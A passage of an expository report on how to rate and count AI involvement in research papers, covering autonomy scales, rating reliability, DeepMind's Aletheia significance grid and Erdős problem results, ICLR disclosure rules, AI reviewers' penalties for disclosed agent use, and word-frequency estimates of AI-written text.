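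The two scales disagree mostly in one direction. A task can reach level 4 only if the AI completes most of it, which implies a C or D, but a D is compatible with level 3, 4 or 5. For example, an AI may write nearly every sentence of a paper while a researcher dictates what each paragraph should argue. Bianchi and colleagues report that only 16.7% of accepted papers at Agents4Science used specialised research agents, and that most researchers relied on general-purpose models. People probably often had to carry the work from one step to the next, even in papers with a D.

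Readers need the share to judge how much human labour AI replaced, and the direction to judge whether the research would have continued if the humans had stopped working. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes recording both by adding the extent and autonomy of AI involvement at each stage to the CRediT record of what the human authors did. A paper could then have, for example, "D, 3" for writing and "D, 4" for analysis.

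### The same number on different scales

Many other scales have appeared, and most also number their levels from 0 or 1 up to 4 or 5. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026) lets authors disclose their AI use as a single rating. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades research by who controls the workflow, carries out the tasks and has authority to validate the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades how much humans intervene, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies the systems themselves. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of a mathematics model rated their own use of AI.

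A number without the name of its scale means very little:

| Scale | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI does large chunks under close human direction | AI does most of the task from a high-level request |
| Caparelli Piochi | AI generates hypotheses and designs experiments; humans validate | AI does independent research from end to end |
| *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* | AI writes routine code; humans write the core algorithms | AI writes much of the data processing and drafts first results |
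| *AutoResearch AI* | AI coordinates large parts of the workflow without routine step-by-step human verification | AI completes the workflow; ordinary execution needs no humans |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | AI chooses and runs experiments within a predefined question | AI forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field that humans define |
| *Autonomous Research Agents* | AI chains several stages together, from idea to report | AI also feeds its results back into the next step |
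| *ZGCM-1* | AI manages routine workflows; humans approve consequential decisions | AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that humans define |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. A team that had a chatbot write the buttons and menus for its plotting software could truthfully report level 3 on the REAL scale, but *AutoResearch AI* defines level 3 as the point where AI begins to lead the research. Anyone comparing published ratings therefore has to check the definitions and sometimes re-rate the papers.

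The scales differ most at the top level. In *ZGCM-1*, level 5 requires the AI to identify research objectives itself. Epoch's level 5 has no such condition, so an agent that was given a one-sentence question and turned it into a finished paper, with nobody checking, would be level 5 on Epoch's scale but level 4 in *ZGCM-1*.

### Combining the stages into one rating

The Agents4Science checklist gives each paper four letters, but counting AI-authored papers requires a single decision about each one. In another version of the invented study of agreeable chatbots, the researchers think of the question without AI. They choose some of the comparisons, and an agent chooses the rest and writes and runs the programs. AI then does almost all the analysis and writing. The paper is rated A for the question, C for the experiments, and D for both the analysis and the writing.

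With the midpoints of the bands, the plain mean is

(2.5 + 72.5 + 97.5 + 97.5) / 4 = 67.5% AI.

If the idea counts for half and the other three stages share the rest equally, it is

0.5 × 2.5 + (72.5 + 97.5 + 97.5) / 6 ≈ 46% AI.

Both averages use the same four letters, but the paper is mostly AI work by one and mostly human work by the other. Someone could instead rate the paper by the stage where AI did the least, or by the stage where it did the most.

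| Rule | Result for A, C, D, D | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 67.5% AI | all stages matter equally, and AI work at one stage offsets human work at another |
| Idea counts for half | about 46% AI | the idea matters as much as everything after it |
| Least automated stage | A, human | a paper is only as automated as the stage that depends most on humans |
| Most automated stage | D, AI | what AI managed at its best stage characterises the whole paper |

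The plain mean gives every stage equal weight, which is itself a choice. It counts an afternoon's thought about the question as much as three months of experiments. Weighting the stages by the hours humans would have needed would better measure how much labour AI replaced. If the idea would have taken 5% of those hours, design and implementation 60%, analysis 15% and writing 20%, the paper would be about 78% AI.

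Giving the idea half the weight reflects the common view that a paper's value lies mostly in its question, but the data don't show that half is the right weight. This paper falls below 50% AI once the idea counts for more than about 45%, so two people who agree on every letter could classify it differently if the weights they give the idea differ by a few points.

Using midpoints also introduces error, because a C can mean anything from 50% to 95%. Taking the lowest and highest values in every band, the plain mean could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, which is still mostly AI. If the idea gets half of the total weight, the range is 40% to about 52%, so the paper could fall on either side of the halfway line.

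Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, a page that lists every paper's ratings, adds up each paper's four letters to give an overall autonomy score out of 12. That maximum implies three points for a D and presumably none for an A. The example would score 0 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. A paper with C at every stage also scores 8, as does one with B, B, D, D. Humans and AI may have worked together throughout the all-C paper, while humans did most of the early work on the other and almost none of the rest. The score also treats the step from B to C as equal to the step from C to D, although the midpoints of B and C are 45 percentage points apart and those of C and D are 25 apart. Averaging Epoch's numbers would involve a similar assumption with even less support, because nobody has shown that moving from 2 to 3 is as large a change as moving from 4 to 5.

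Rating a paper by its least automated stage avoids such arithmetic. This rule suits the question of whether AI can do research without people, since a single stage that needs a human can hold up the rest. Bianchi and colleagues report that 23.3% of submissions were D at their least automated stage and 56.7% were at least C. But the rule gives A, D, D, D the same result as A, A, A, A, so it would miss nearly all progress in automation until the last human stage was automated. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Splitting a stage can only leave the rating the same or make it more human. For example, separating design from code can turn one C into an A and a D.

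Rating a paper by its most automated stage has the opposite fault. *Autonomous Research Agents* assigns each system the highest level it has reached, which is reasonable in a survey of what systems can do. Applied to papers, the rule would count a study as AI work even if humans spent a year making the discoveries and a model only wrote them up. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* follows the same rule, but its experiment only required typical examples of each kind of AI-use statement.

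*ZGCM-1* argues that a level for each task describes AI involvement better than one level for the whole workflow. Its developers found that AI reached level 4 in operational work such as experimentation and deployment, but only level 2 in designing the model architecture and the learning algorithm. Separate levels work well for a single paper. Counting AI-authored papers still requires a rule for combining the letters, but if the separate letters are published too, other people can apply their own rule.

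### How reliable the ratings are

Authors know better than anyone what the AI did in their paper, but they also have a reason to overstate or understate it, depending on the venue. *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) describes Agents4Science as the first venue to require AI authorship. Papers with mostly human work were ineligible there, so authors had a reason to rate the AI's share high. About 43% of submissions still reported a low AI share (A or B) for at least one stage, so some authors clearly resisted that incentive.

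At other venues, authors have an incentive to report less AI involvement. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* took 150 real submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, changed only the AI-use statement, and had six AI reviewers rate the different versions. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with authors reviewing each step. Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. The study is preliminary, used one wording per level, and did not test human reviewers, but an author who suspects such a penalty has a reason to describe an agent as an assistant. A self-rated C might therefore describe quite different papers at Agents4Science and at an ordinary conference.

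Honest authors can get the letters wrong too. Bianchi and colleagues define the bands as percentages of human and AI contribution but don't say what to measure, which could be hours, lines of code or decisions. A text that an AI wrote from a researcher's detailed outline will get a D from someone who counts words but may get a B from someone who counts ideas. Most people also couldn't estimate the human and AI shares of months of work precisely enough to apply the line at 95%. *LECTOR* mentions that a human had to remove leftover instructions from the checklists. An AI may therefore have filled in the checklists too, in which case the rating is partly the AI's account of its own work.

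A one-letter rating error matters more under some rules than others. If the researchers in the example had discussed their question with a chatbot and rated the idea B instead of A, the plain mean would rise from 67.5% to about 74%. If the idea carried half the total weight, the score would rise from 46% to 58%, and the paper would then count as AI-authored.

An outside rater has no stake in the paper but usually has less information. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* sorted the AI-use statements of 61 papers under writing, 37 under code, 37 under research help and 24 under agent. Most statements said that AI "assisted", which could describe almost any share of the work. When a statement was vague, the study chose the lowest level it could mean. This rule is sensible and consistent, but it makes 24 a cautious count for agents. The study's description of its method doesn't mention a second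 person sorting the statements independently.

The obvious test is to have a second rater repeat the sorting, but no such result seems to have been published for the Agents4Science letters, Epoch's rubric or Caparelli Piochi's levels. *ZGCM-1* places the design of architectures and learning algorithms at level 2 but adds that these "never exceed L3". Ratings of the same kind of work apparently varied by a level within one team, which is at most a hint about how well two raters would agree.

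Agents4Science did compare raters on paper quality. Its three AI reviewers used the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned against human scores from earlier conferences. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was only 0.48, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 4.23 on a six-point scale. Quality is probably harder to judge than who wrote the code, but the result shows that a shared rubric doesn't ensure agreement between raters.

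Raw agreement would be a misleading measure here, because when most papers receive the same letter two raters will often match by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people rate the writing stage of many papers, and each gives D to 55%, C to 30%, B to 10% and A to 5%. They would agree on about 40% of papers by chance (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.05²). If they agreed on 70%, kappa would be about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between A and D more than one between C and D, which suits an ordered scale.

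The conference has made its papers, reviews and checklists public, so anyone could run this test. Comparing ratings from people who saw only the authors' explanations would show whether they understand the letters the same way. Raters would also need records of the work, such as prompts, logs and drafts, to check whether the letters are accurate.

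## Rating the AI's role separately from the importance of the result

A scale of AI involvement doesn't measure the importance of a result. A paper rated D at every stage could settle a famous conjecture or answer a question nobody had looked at for forty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends reporting scientific significance separately from autonomy, along with capability, generality, scale, reliability and risk.

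*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, February 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed attempt to rate both the AI's role and the importance of the result. It proposes a grid for mathematics with one on each axis, an idea taken from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The team used the grid to classify the results of its own agent, Aletheia. One component of Aletheia writes a solution, a second checks it for mistakes and a third revises it, until the solution passes the check or the attempts run out.

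Often only a handful of people can judge a result in research mathematics, so misleading claims about AI spread easily among everyone else. AI companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate. Feng and colleagues add that mathematicians do too, because overstating the AI's part in their work brings them publicity. At an ordinary machine-learning conference, by contrast, authors might fear being penalized for the AI's involvement.

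### The two axes

The AI's contribution has three degrees:

- **H, primarily human:** humans produce the core mathematics. The AI's part is minor, such as a literature search, basic calculations or routine proofs that the human author could have written.
- **C, human-AI collaboration:** both contribute something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** the AI generates all the core mathematics without any essential human intervention, although humans are still responsible for the paper.

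If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, the work is still rated H, even if it would never have happened without the AI.

The significance scale has five levels. The table defines them and shows where the team placed its own results. The numbered problems come from a website that collects questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

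| Significance | Definition | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | | | Erdős 652, 654, 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | new, but below the standard of a professional research paper | | | Erdős 1051 |
| 2: publication grade | publishable in a reputable research journal | arithmetic volumes; complexity bounds | independence polynomials; generalised Erdős 1051 | eigenweights |
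| 3: major advance | published in one of the top five general mathematics journals | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | important for a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | | | |

Level 2 deliberately covers the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential, because the team saw no other way to avoid disputes about human work. The five papers at that level had only been submitted to journals for review, so "publication grade" was the team's own prediction. Some raters had also written the papers.

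The boundary between H and C depends partly on what the human authors could have done without the AI, which is hard to establish. For the complexity-bounds paper, one author, a number theorist, had already proved a bound that was good enough for the paper's purpose. Aletheia then found a better bound than any human or other AI had managed, and the authors adopted its argument. Feng and colleagues still rate the paper H, because the AI's part is small and, in their view, the authors could have supplied it themselves. That may be true, but the authors had not found the better bound before Aletheia did.

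### The eigenweights paper

The only paper at A2 is *Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (Feng, 2026), by one of the team's leaders. It concerns a formula that Feng and two colleagues, Yun and Zhang, had found earlier for the volumes of certain geometric spaces. The formula depends on constants called eigenweights, which the three had worked out only in simple cases.

The project began almost by accident, with an internal benchmark that included one family of eigenweights whose values the three mathematicians already knew. At first, no model could find those values. When one did, the mathematicians liked its proof better than their own and put it in their earlier paper, the "arithmetic volumes" paper in the grid. The team then gave Aletheia the general problem for three families of groups, one after another, and each answer was fully correct. Aletheia's method came from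 algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians, and also settled several questions they had left open.

AI produced all the mathematics, while humans posed the questions and wrote the final text. Feng is the only listed author, although he states in the abstract that the paper documents the work of an AI agent. The team held that only humans should author research papers, even when an AI contributes enough to earn co-authorship by traditional standards. Its main reason, like the journals', was accountability. It added that authors are also responsible for the exposition and for crediting earlier work, which a formal check of the proof cannot guarantee. The team went further than the journals by having humans write the final versions.

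That decision would change the paper's rating on other scales. On the Agents4Science checklist, the paper would probably be rated A or B for writing, however much of the mathematics came from the AI. A count that included only papers the AI produced from start to finish would exclude it, which seems wrong for a field where the proof is most of a paper's contribution.

### The independence-polynomials paper

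Lee and Seo (2026), in *Lower bounds for multivariate independence polynomials and their generalisations*, studied networks in which two neighbouring points can never both be occupied. Physicists use such networks as a model of gas molecules that repel one another. Each point i has a weight λᵢ. A permitted arrangement contributes the product of the weights of its occupied points (1 if there are none), and the sum over all permitted arrangements is the independence polynomial, Z. Lee and Seo proved that

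Z ≥ ∏ (1 + (dᵢ + 1)λᵢ)^(1/(dᵢ + 1)),

where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of point i, and the product runs over all the points. For two connected points with weights 1 and 4, Z = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the bound is √3 × √9 ≈ 5.2. Other mathematicians had already proved the case in which all the weights are equal.

The proof uses a standard technique, removing one point at a time, to reduce the theorem to an inequality about one point and its neighbours. Lee and Seo "essentially outsourced" that inequality, and Aletheia proved it. Lee and Seo then combined its proof with correct proofs from other models to get a cleaner argument.

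For a harder theorem, with two types of molecule, Aletheia's output was closer to an incomplete sketch than to a proof, but it contained several of the main ideas. Lee and Seo worked out the details, and in two places they kept only the AI's statements and wrote their own proofs by different methods. The AI supplied much of the strategy and the humans did the technical work, the reverse of the usual division of labour. The theorem would count as mostly human if rated by hours, but might count as mostly AI if rated by ideas. Rating it C avoids choosing between these measures, because C requires only that both sides contributed something essential.

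### The run on 700 Erdős problems

According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began his list of Erdős problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. A problem marked "open" on the list may therefore have a published solution that nobody has connected with it.

In December 2025 the DeepMind team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The run is unusually good evidence because people mostly report only the successes of AI on these problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* gives the figures:

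| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| problems attempted | 700 |
| answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| answers that human graders could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| technically correct answers | 63 |
| correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| problems with a new solution, full or partial | 4 |

The graders found 137 of the 200 answers fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but worthless, because Aletheia had interpreted the question in a way Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Formal verification would not solve this problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can accept a proof of a formal statement that fails to capture the original question.

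For five of the 13 remaining problems, Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution. For four others it worked out a solution, but the human checkers then found an earlier one in print. Problem 1089, for example, follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had answered Erdős. That leaves four problems, about 0.6% of the 700, for which Aletheia found the first known solution. Two of these solutions were complete, and the other two each covered one part of a multi-part problem. The team's experts thought that none of the four deserved a paper of its own, although humans and AI later generalised the solution to problem 1051 and turned the result into a paper.

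Even the figure of four is provisional. The 5 February revision of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery, which reduced the number of autonomous solutions to five. The count was down to four by March, but the March paper lists problem 935 as a rediscovery in one place and as an A0 result in another.

A rediscovery can also cast doubt on the autonomy rating, because the core mathematics may have come from a human. The team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not taken these solutions directly from the literature. But a model may also reproduce something from its training data without identifying the source, which the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

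### Interaction cards

To show how a paper earned its place on the first axis, Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card". The card lists in order what the humans asked or did and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The one for the generalised version of problem 1051 has five steps:

1. Humans give Aletheia the problem as Erdős and Graham stated it in 1980.
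2. Aletheia returns a correct solution.
3. Humans state and prove a more general version, then ask for a "meaningful, interesting generalization".
4. Gemini Deep Think, the model on which the team built Aletheia, proposes one, with an argument that is not rigorous.
5. Humans generalise the theorem further, prove it rigorously and find examples showing that the result is the best possible.

A reader can see from this why the solution to problem 1051 is rated A but the paper developed from it is rated C. The card for the eigenweights paper has only three questions and three complete answers, which supports its A rating. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can also follow the link and compare the AI's raw proof with the published one.

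Authors write these cards themselves, however, and can make mistakes. The card for the independence-polynomials paper credits the first proof to Gemini 3 Deep Think. Elsewhere in the same paper Feng and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Lee and Seo credit Aletheia. Several models proved the inequality, so the rating doesn't depend on which one found the first proof, but a reader would expect to find the answer on the card. The card also leaves out Aristotle, another AI system, which Lee and Seo used to translate the second proof into a form that a computer can check.

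A single card may be too simple to record how real work happens. Feng and colleagues write that their interactions were clean enough to fit the format, but also that the exchange behind the generalised 1051 paper was "too messy to replicate exactly". They accept that other projects may need a different format. They suggest a possible minimum for any result at C or A, which is to publish the most important prompts and the outputs that contain the AI's essential new ideas.

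### Tao's public list

The mathematician Terence Tao started a community wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. Scientific American reports that, by his list, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. They did this mostly through a more powerful kind of literature search, so an entry doesn't mean that an AI solved the problem.

Tao describes the cases as a spectrum. Solutions that AI found entirely by itself are at one end. These tend to be short and use a standard technique, and in many cases somebody later found a very similar result in the literature. Solutions that AI produced by modifying existing ones come next. According to Tao, results with more AI involvement tend to be easier or less novel.

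The DeepMind team sorted its 13 correct answers in a similar way, into autonomous resolutions, partial solutions, independent rediscoveries and literature identifications. These categories distinguish between finding a published proof, producing a proof that already existed and producing a new one. The grid has no place for literature identifications, because they contain no new result to rate. But finding a forgotten paper is useful and seems to be most of what AI has done for Bloom's list so far, so a scheme that omitted it would give a poor picture of how AI helps mathematicians.

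Tao's list is better suited to that purpose than to counting AI-authored results. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) catalogues claims that AI helped to settle open problems, and similarly warns that its catalogue is evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not a definitive count of problems that AI has solved. Some claims turn out to be weaker than they first appear. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, including number 397, which turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the mathematical olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard those problems as low-hanging fruit.

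### Whether a count needs the second axis

If every result rated A counted as AI-authored, Aletheia would have five: the four Erdős problems and the eigenweights. Only one would count if results also had to be of publication grade.

Counting papers instead of results removes some trivial work, since nobody wrote a separate paper on each of the four Erdős solutions. This filter works only as long as writing a paper takes effort. Once AI can generate papers easily, a paper's existence is hardly evidence that anyone thought the result worth publishing.

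Minor papers distort the count most when it is used to compare AI with humans. Suppose AI produced 30 of a field's 100 papers last year, 24 of them minor, and humans produced the other 70, 14 of them minor. AI's share would be 30% of all papers but only about 10% (6 of 62) of the papers that were more than minor. The trade-off Tao describes would produce this kind of gap.

A minor result may not have replaced any human work. Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". If no mathematician was going to work on them, an AI that solved them added to research without automating any human work.

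But judging significance is slow. Level 3 requires publication in a top journal, and peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. Experts may also disagree about whether a result is correct. FirstProof is a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had withheld from publication. Aletheia answered six, and seven experts split five to two over whether one of the answers was correct. The team would have considered another answer worth publishing if mathematicians had not already solved the problem. The significance of an AI's result can therefore depend on whether somebody else solved the problem first, which has little to do with how capable or autonomous the AI was.

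A judgement can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement, dated 20 May, that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. That result may well belong at level 3, but anyone applying the definition strictly would have to wait for a journal to publish it.

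A count of AI-authored papers needs only a minimum standard of importance, which is that the result is new and answers the question the paper claims to answer. Specialists can usually check this long before they can judge how important the result is. The DeepMind team checked 212 answers in about two months, although it then had to lower its number of new solutions twice. Whoever keeps the count should therefore publish the list of papers with it, so that others can later remove rediscoveries and add ratings of importance.

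## Establishing what the AI did

To place a paper on any of these scales, a rater first has to find out what the AI did. The AI-use statement is the easiest evidence to get, because it is in the paper. A rater can also check the paper's wording for signs of AI. Prompts, logs and code histories are better evidence for most stages of the work, but authors rarely publish them.

### What ICLR asks authors to report

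ICLR makes its submissions public and recently tightened its rules on AI-use statements, so it is a good place to see how well such statements work.

ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form, but let them choose the wording. Its examples of use ranged from improving grammar to generating ideas and experiment code. It also required a human author for accountability, even if a model had produced all of the research.

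The 2027 rules are more detailed. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to have a section on AI use. Authors must report AI help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, writing proofs and interpreting results, among other tasks. ICLR only recommends disclosure for a second group of tasks, which includes brainstorming, drafting parts of the paper, and creating or editing software code. An author whose agent wrote the training program could classify that work as "implement methods", which must be disclosed, or as "create or edit software code", where disclosure is optional. Neither group includes running experiments, so an author could follow the list without disclosing that an agent ran all of them.

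ICLR's sample statement also lists the compulsory tasks for which the authors did not use AI. If authors follow the sample, readers can distinguish a task done without AI from one that nobody thought to mention. The sample contains a ready-made assurance that the authors reviewed all AI-assisted work, much like GAIDeT's sentence about full supervision. However, ICLR asks authors to elaborate, for instance by saying that two of them tested the code.

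ICLR has few ways to check what an AI did in a paper. ICLR (2025) warned that it would reject, without review, papers whose authors had used language models extensively and not disclosed it. In practice it acted only when one of the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. In March 2026, ICLR reported that it had enforced the rules on papers largely by finding references to publications that do not exist. Authors who had an agent do everything, checked the references and disclosed nothing would probably not have been caught.

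Other conferences ask for less. In 2025, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, asked authors to describe their use of language models only if it was an important part of the method. A missing statement is therefore weaker evidence about AI use at NeurIPS 2025 than at ICLR 2026. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure policies at only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences.

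### What authors report

Mohapatra and Pruthi also used a language model to find and label the AI-use statements in the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. About 64% of the papers had one. Of these statements, 96.5% mentioned editing, 16.1% creating or editing code, and 2.1% generating synthetic data. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, 40% of accepted papers had a statement, and 81.4% of those statements mentioned editing and 23.3% mentioned code. The model's task labels are reasonably reliable, scoring about 91% against the labels three researchers gave 100 statements by hand.

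The same study asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose each kind of use, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI had most of the initiative and the author supervised it loosely. Authors therefore mostly report the use that their readers care least about. This may be partly because editing is the most common use, but 16.1% for code looks low beside the figure cited earlier, that 47% of developers use AI tools every day.

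One three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlap in authorship did not explain the repetition. In it, the authors declare that the model took no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. That may be true of all 95 papers, but the teams are unlikely to have written the same text independently.

For ICLR 2027, with its compulsory section, the evidence comes from *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, by Jens Leysen and colleagues at the University of Antwerp. The 159 statements that they sorted into four levels came from submissions drawn at random:

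| Level | Papers | Share | What the level covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61 | 38% | editing, translation, literature search, formatting, figures |
| Code | 37 | 23% | help with programs, such as debugging |
| Research help | 37 | 23% | ideas, feedback on design, analysis or proofs, which the authors then act on |
| Agent | 24 | 15% | research work that the AI did largely on its own |

None of the 159 reported using no AI, and 98 reported using it for more than help with writing. The two ICLR studies used different counting methods, and the tools improved in the year between them, so it is unclear how much the new rules contributed to the change. The task list probably helped, since it includes uses that authors might not have thought worth mentioning.

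In most of the 24 papers in the agent group, the authors reported only one or two tasks that the AI did on its own, so not all of these papers are AI-led. One team, for example, wrote that an AI assistant "executed the runs on the authors' hardware", but humans could still have designed every experiment. The sample is also small, so from sampling error alone, the agent share of all ICLR 2027 submissions could be anywhere from about 10% to 21%.

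### The penalty for reporting an agent

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Leysen and colleagues varied only the AI-use statement on 150 of these papers. One version reported no AI use. Four others matched the levels in the table and were modelled on real statements. In the agent version, the authors reported that AI tools had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, and that humans had reviewed each step. In the last version, which had no real counterpart, they reported that AI had done everything.

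Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews of these papers. One, Jev, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. The team asked the other five, language models from Anthropic and Google, for either a rating alone or a written review followed by a rating. Ratings run from 0 to 10, with two points between neighbouring verdicts such as "weak accept" and "accept". The table gives the average change from the same paper's rating under the no-AI statement.

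| Reviewer | Agent, rating alone | Agent, after a review | AI author, rating alone | AI author, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | | −2.42 | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

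The AI-author penalty was statistically significant for every reviewer, but the agent penalty was significant only for Jev, Sonnet and Argon. For lesser help, the average differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points. None was significant, and no confidence interval extended more than 0.21 points below zero. Any penalty for lesser help is therefore probably no more than about a tenth of the distance between two verdicts.

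The agent penalties are also small, but a small drop can matter to a paper near the acceptance line. The team simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer rates every paper and the best 27.4% get in, then added the agent statement to the accepted papers one at a time. Some would have failed a second review even without the statement, because the reviewers are inconsistent. Under the reviewers that penalised the statement significantly, adding it raised the share of accepted papers that were rejected by a further 8 to 18 percentage points. The result depends heavily on how the conference turns a reviewer's output into a rating. With Jev's probability-weighted average, which separates papers much more finely than its most likely rating, the increase was 77 points instead of 13. Real conferences use several reviewers and an area chair, so none of these figures carries over directly.

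The study has limits beyond its single wording per level and its lack of human reviewers. Its agent statement is blunter than most real ones. The AI-author statement is the only one reporting AI use that doesn't say the authors take responsibility for the content, so the reviewers may have reacted partly to that omission. All the papers came from one conference, and the language models used as reviewers did little reasoning before they answered and included none from OpenAI. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

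Still, the penalty begins at the level that matters most for classification, and going by these results, an author would avoid it by describing the agent as an assistant. The agent group is therefore probably missing some papers that are now under "research help."

Authors have other reasons to say little about their use of AI. *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026), written by the owner of a company that edits and translates papers, reports a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from texts. Many researchers apparently regard using AI to write as close to plagiarism, and some know that publishers rarely check. This is one business owner's impression, though it comes from someone whose customers make these requests.

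Leysen and colleagues suggest conferences could require the statement but hide it from AI reviewers. This would remove the penalty they measured, but authors would still have to trust human reviewers not to hold the statement against them.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Text detection doesn't depend on what authors choose to report. The simplest methods are based on words that language models overuse, such as "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcase".

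To measure AI use this way, researchers need to know how often each word appears in human and in AI writing. *New Study: AI-generated text surges in research papers* (2025), a news report, describes how James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues found out. They took paragraphs from papers older than ChatGPT, had a model summarise each one, and then had it write a full paragraph from the summary. This gave them human and AI versions of the same content. The frequency of a word in a new set of papers should then be a mixture:

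observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency,

where α is the share of AI text. Suppose "pivotal" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 9 in 1,000 in AI abstracts. If it makes up 3 in 1,000 in this year's abstracts, α is (3 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 25%. The real calculation uses many words at once and finds the α that makes the whole set of observed counts most probable.

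Another method needs no samples of AI-written text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) looked for style words whose frequency rose abruptly once language models appeared. They concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The figure is a minimum because an AI can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

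He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, applied the mixture method to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from 5,114 journals and found that AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use in that quarter for every one that disclosed it.

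The ratio of 40 to 1 implies an α of about 17% for the abstracts as a group. AI could have written 17% of the abstracts in full, or half the text of a third of them, in which case twice as many papers would have used AI. However, He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed any made only in a cover letter or on a submission form. Some of the undisclosed use was also language polishing, which many publishers don't require authors to report.

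The ratio cannot apply everywhere. At ICLR 2026, 64% of papers had a statement, so even if every paper used AI, there would be only about 1.6 papers using AI for each one disclosing it. Asking authors about AI use also seems to increase disclosure. According to Nair, writing for Enago, a company that sells services to authors, a detector flagged 36% of the abstracts submitted to the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, and 9% of authors disclosed AI use when the submission form asked about it, a ratio of 4 to 1. Anyone correcting a count for missed papers would therefore need a ratio from the same kind of venue.

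More recent estimates are far higher. 0dev's *Study Finds Over 70% of English Biomedical Papers Use AI-Assisted Writing*, a short summary on a small website, cites an estimate by a team led by Lena Holzwarth that about 77% of English-language biomedical papers in 2025 used AI-assisted writing, up from 19% in 2023. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports an even higher share for papers published in December. If nine papers in ten show signs of AI, finding such signs in a particular paper barely distinguishes it from the rest.

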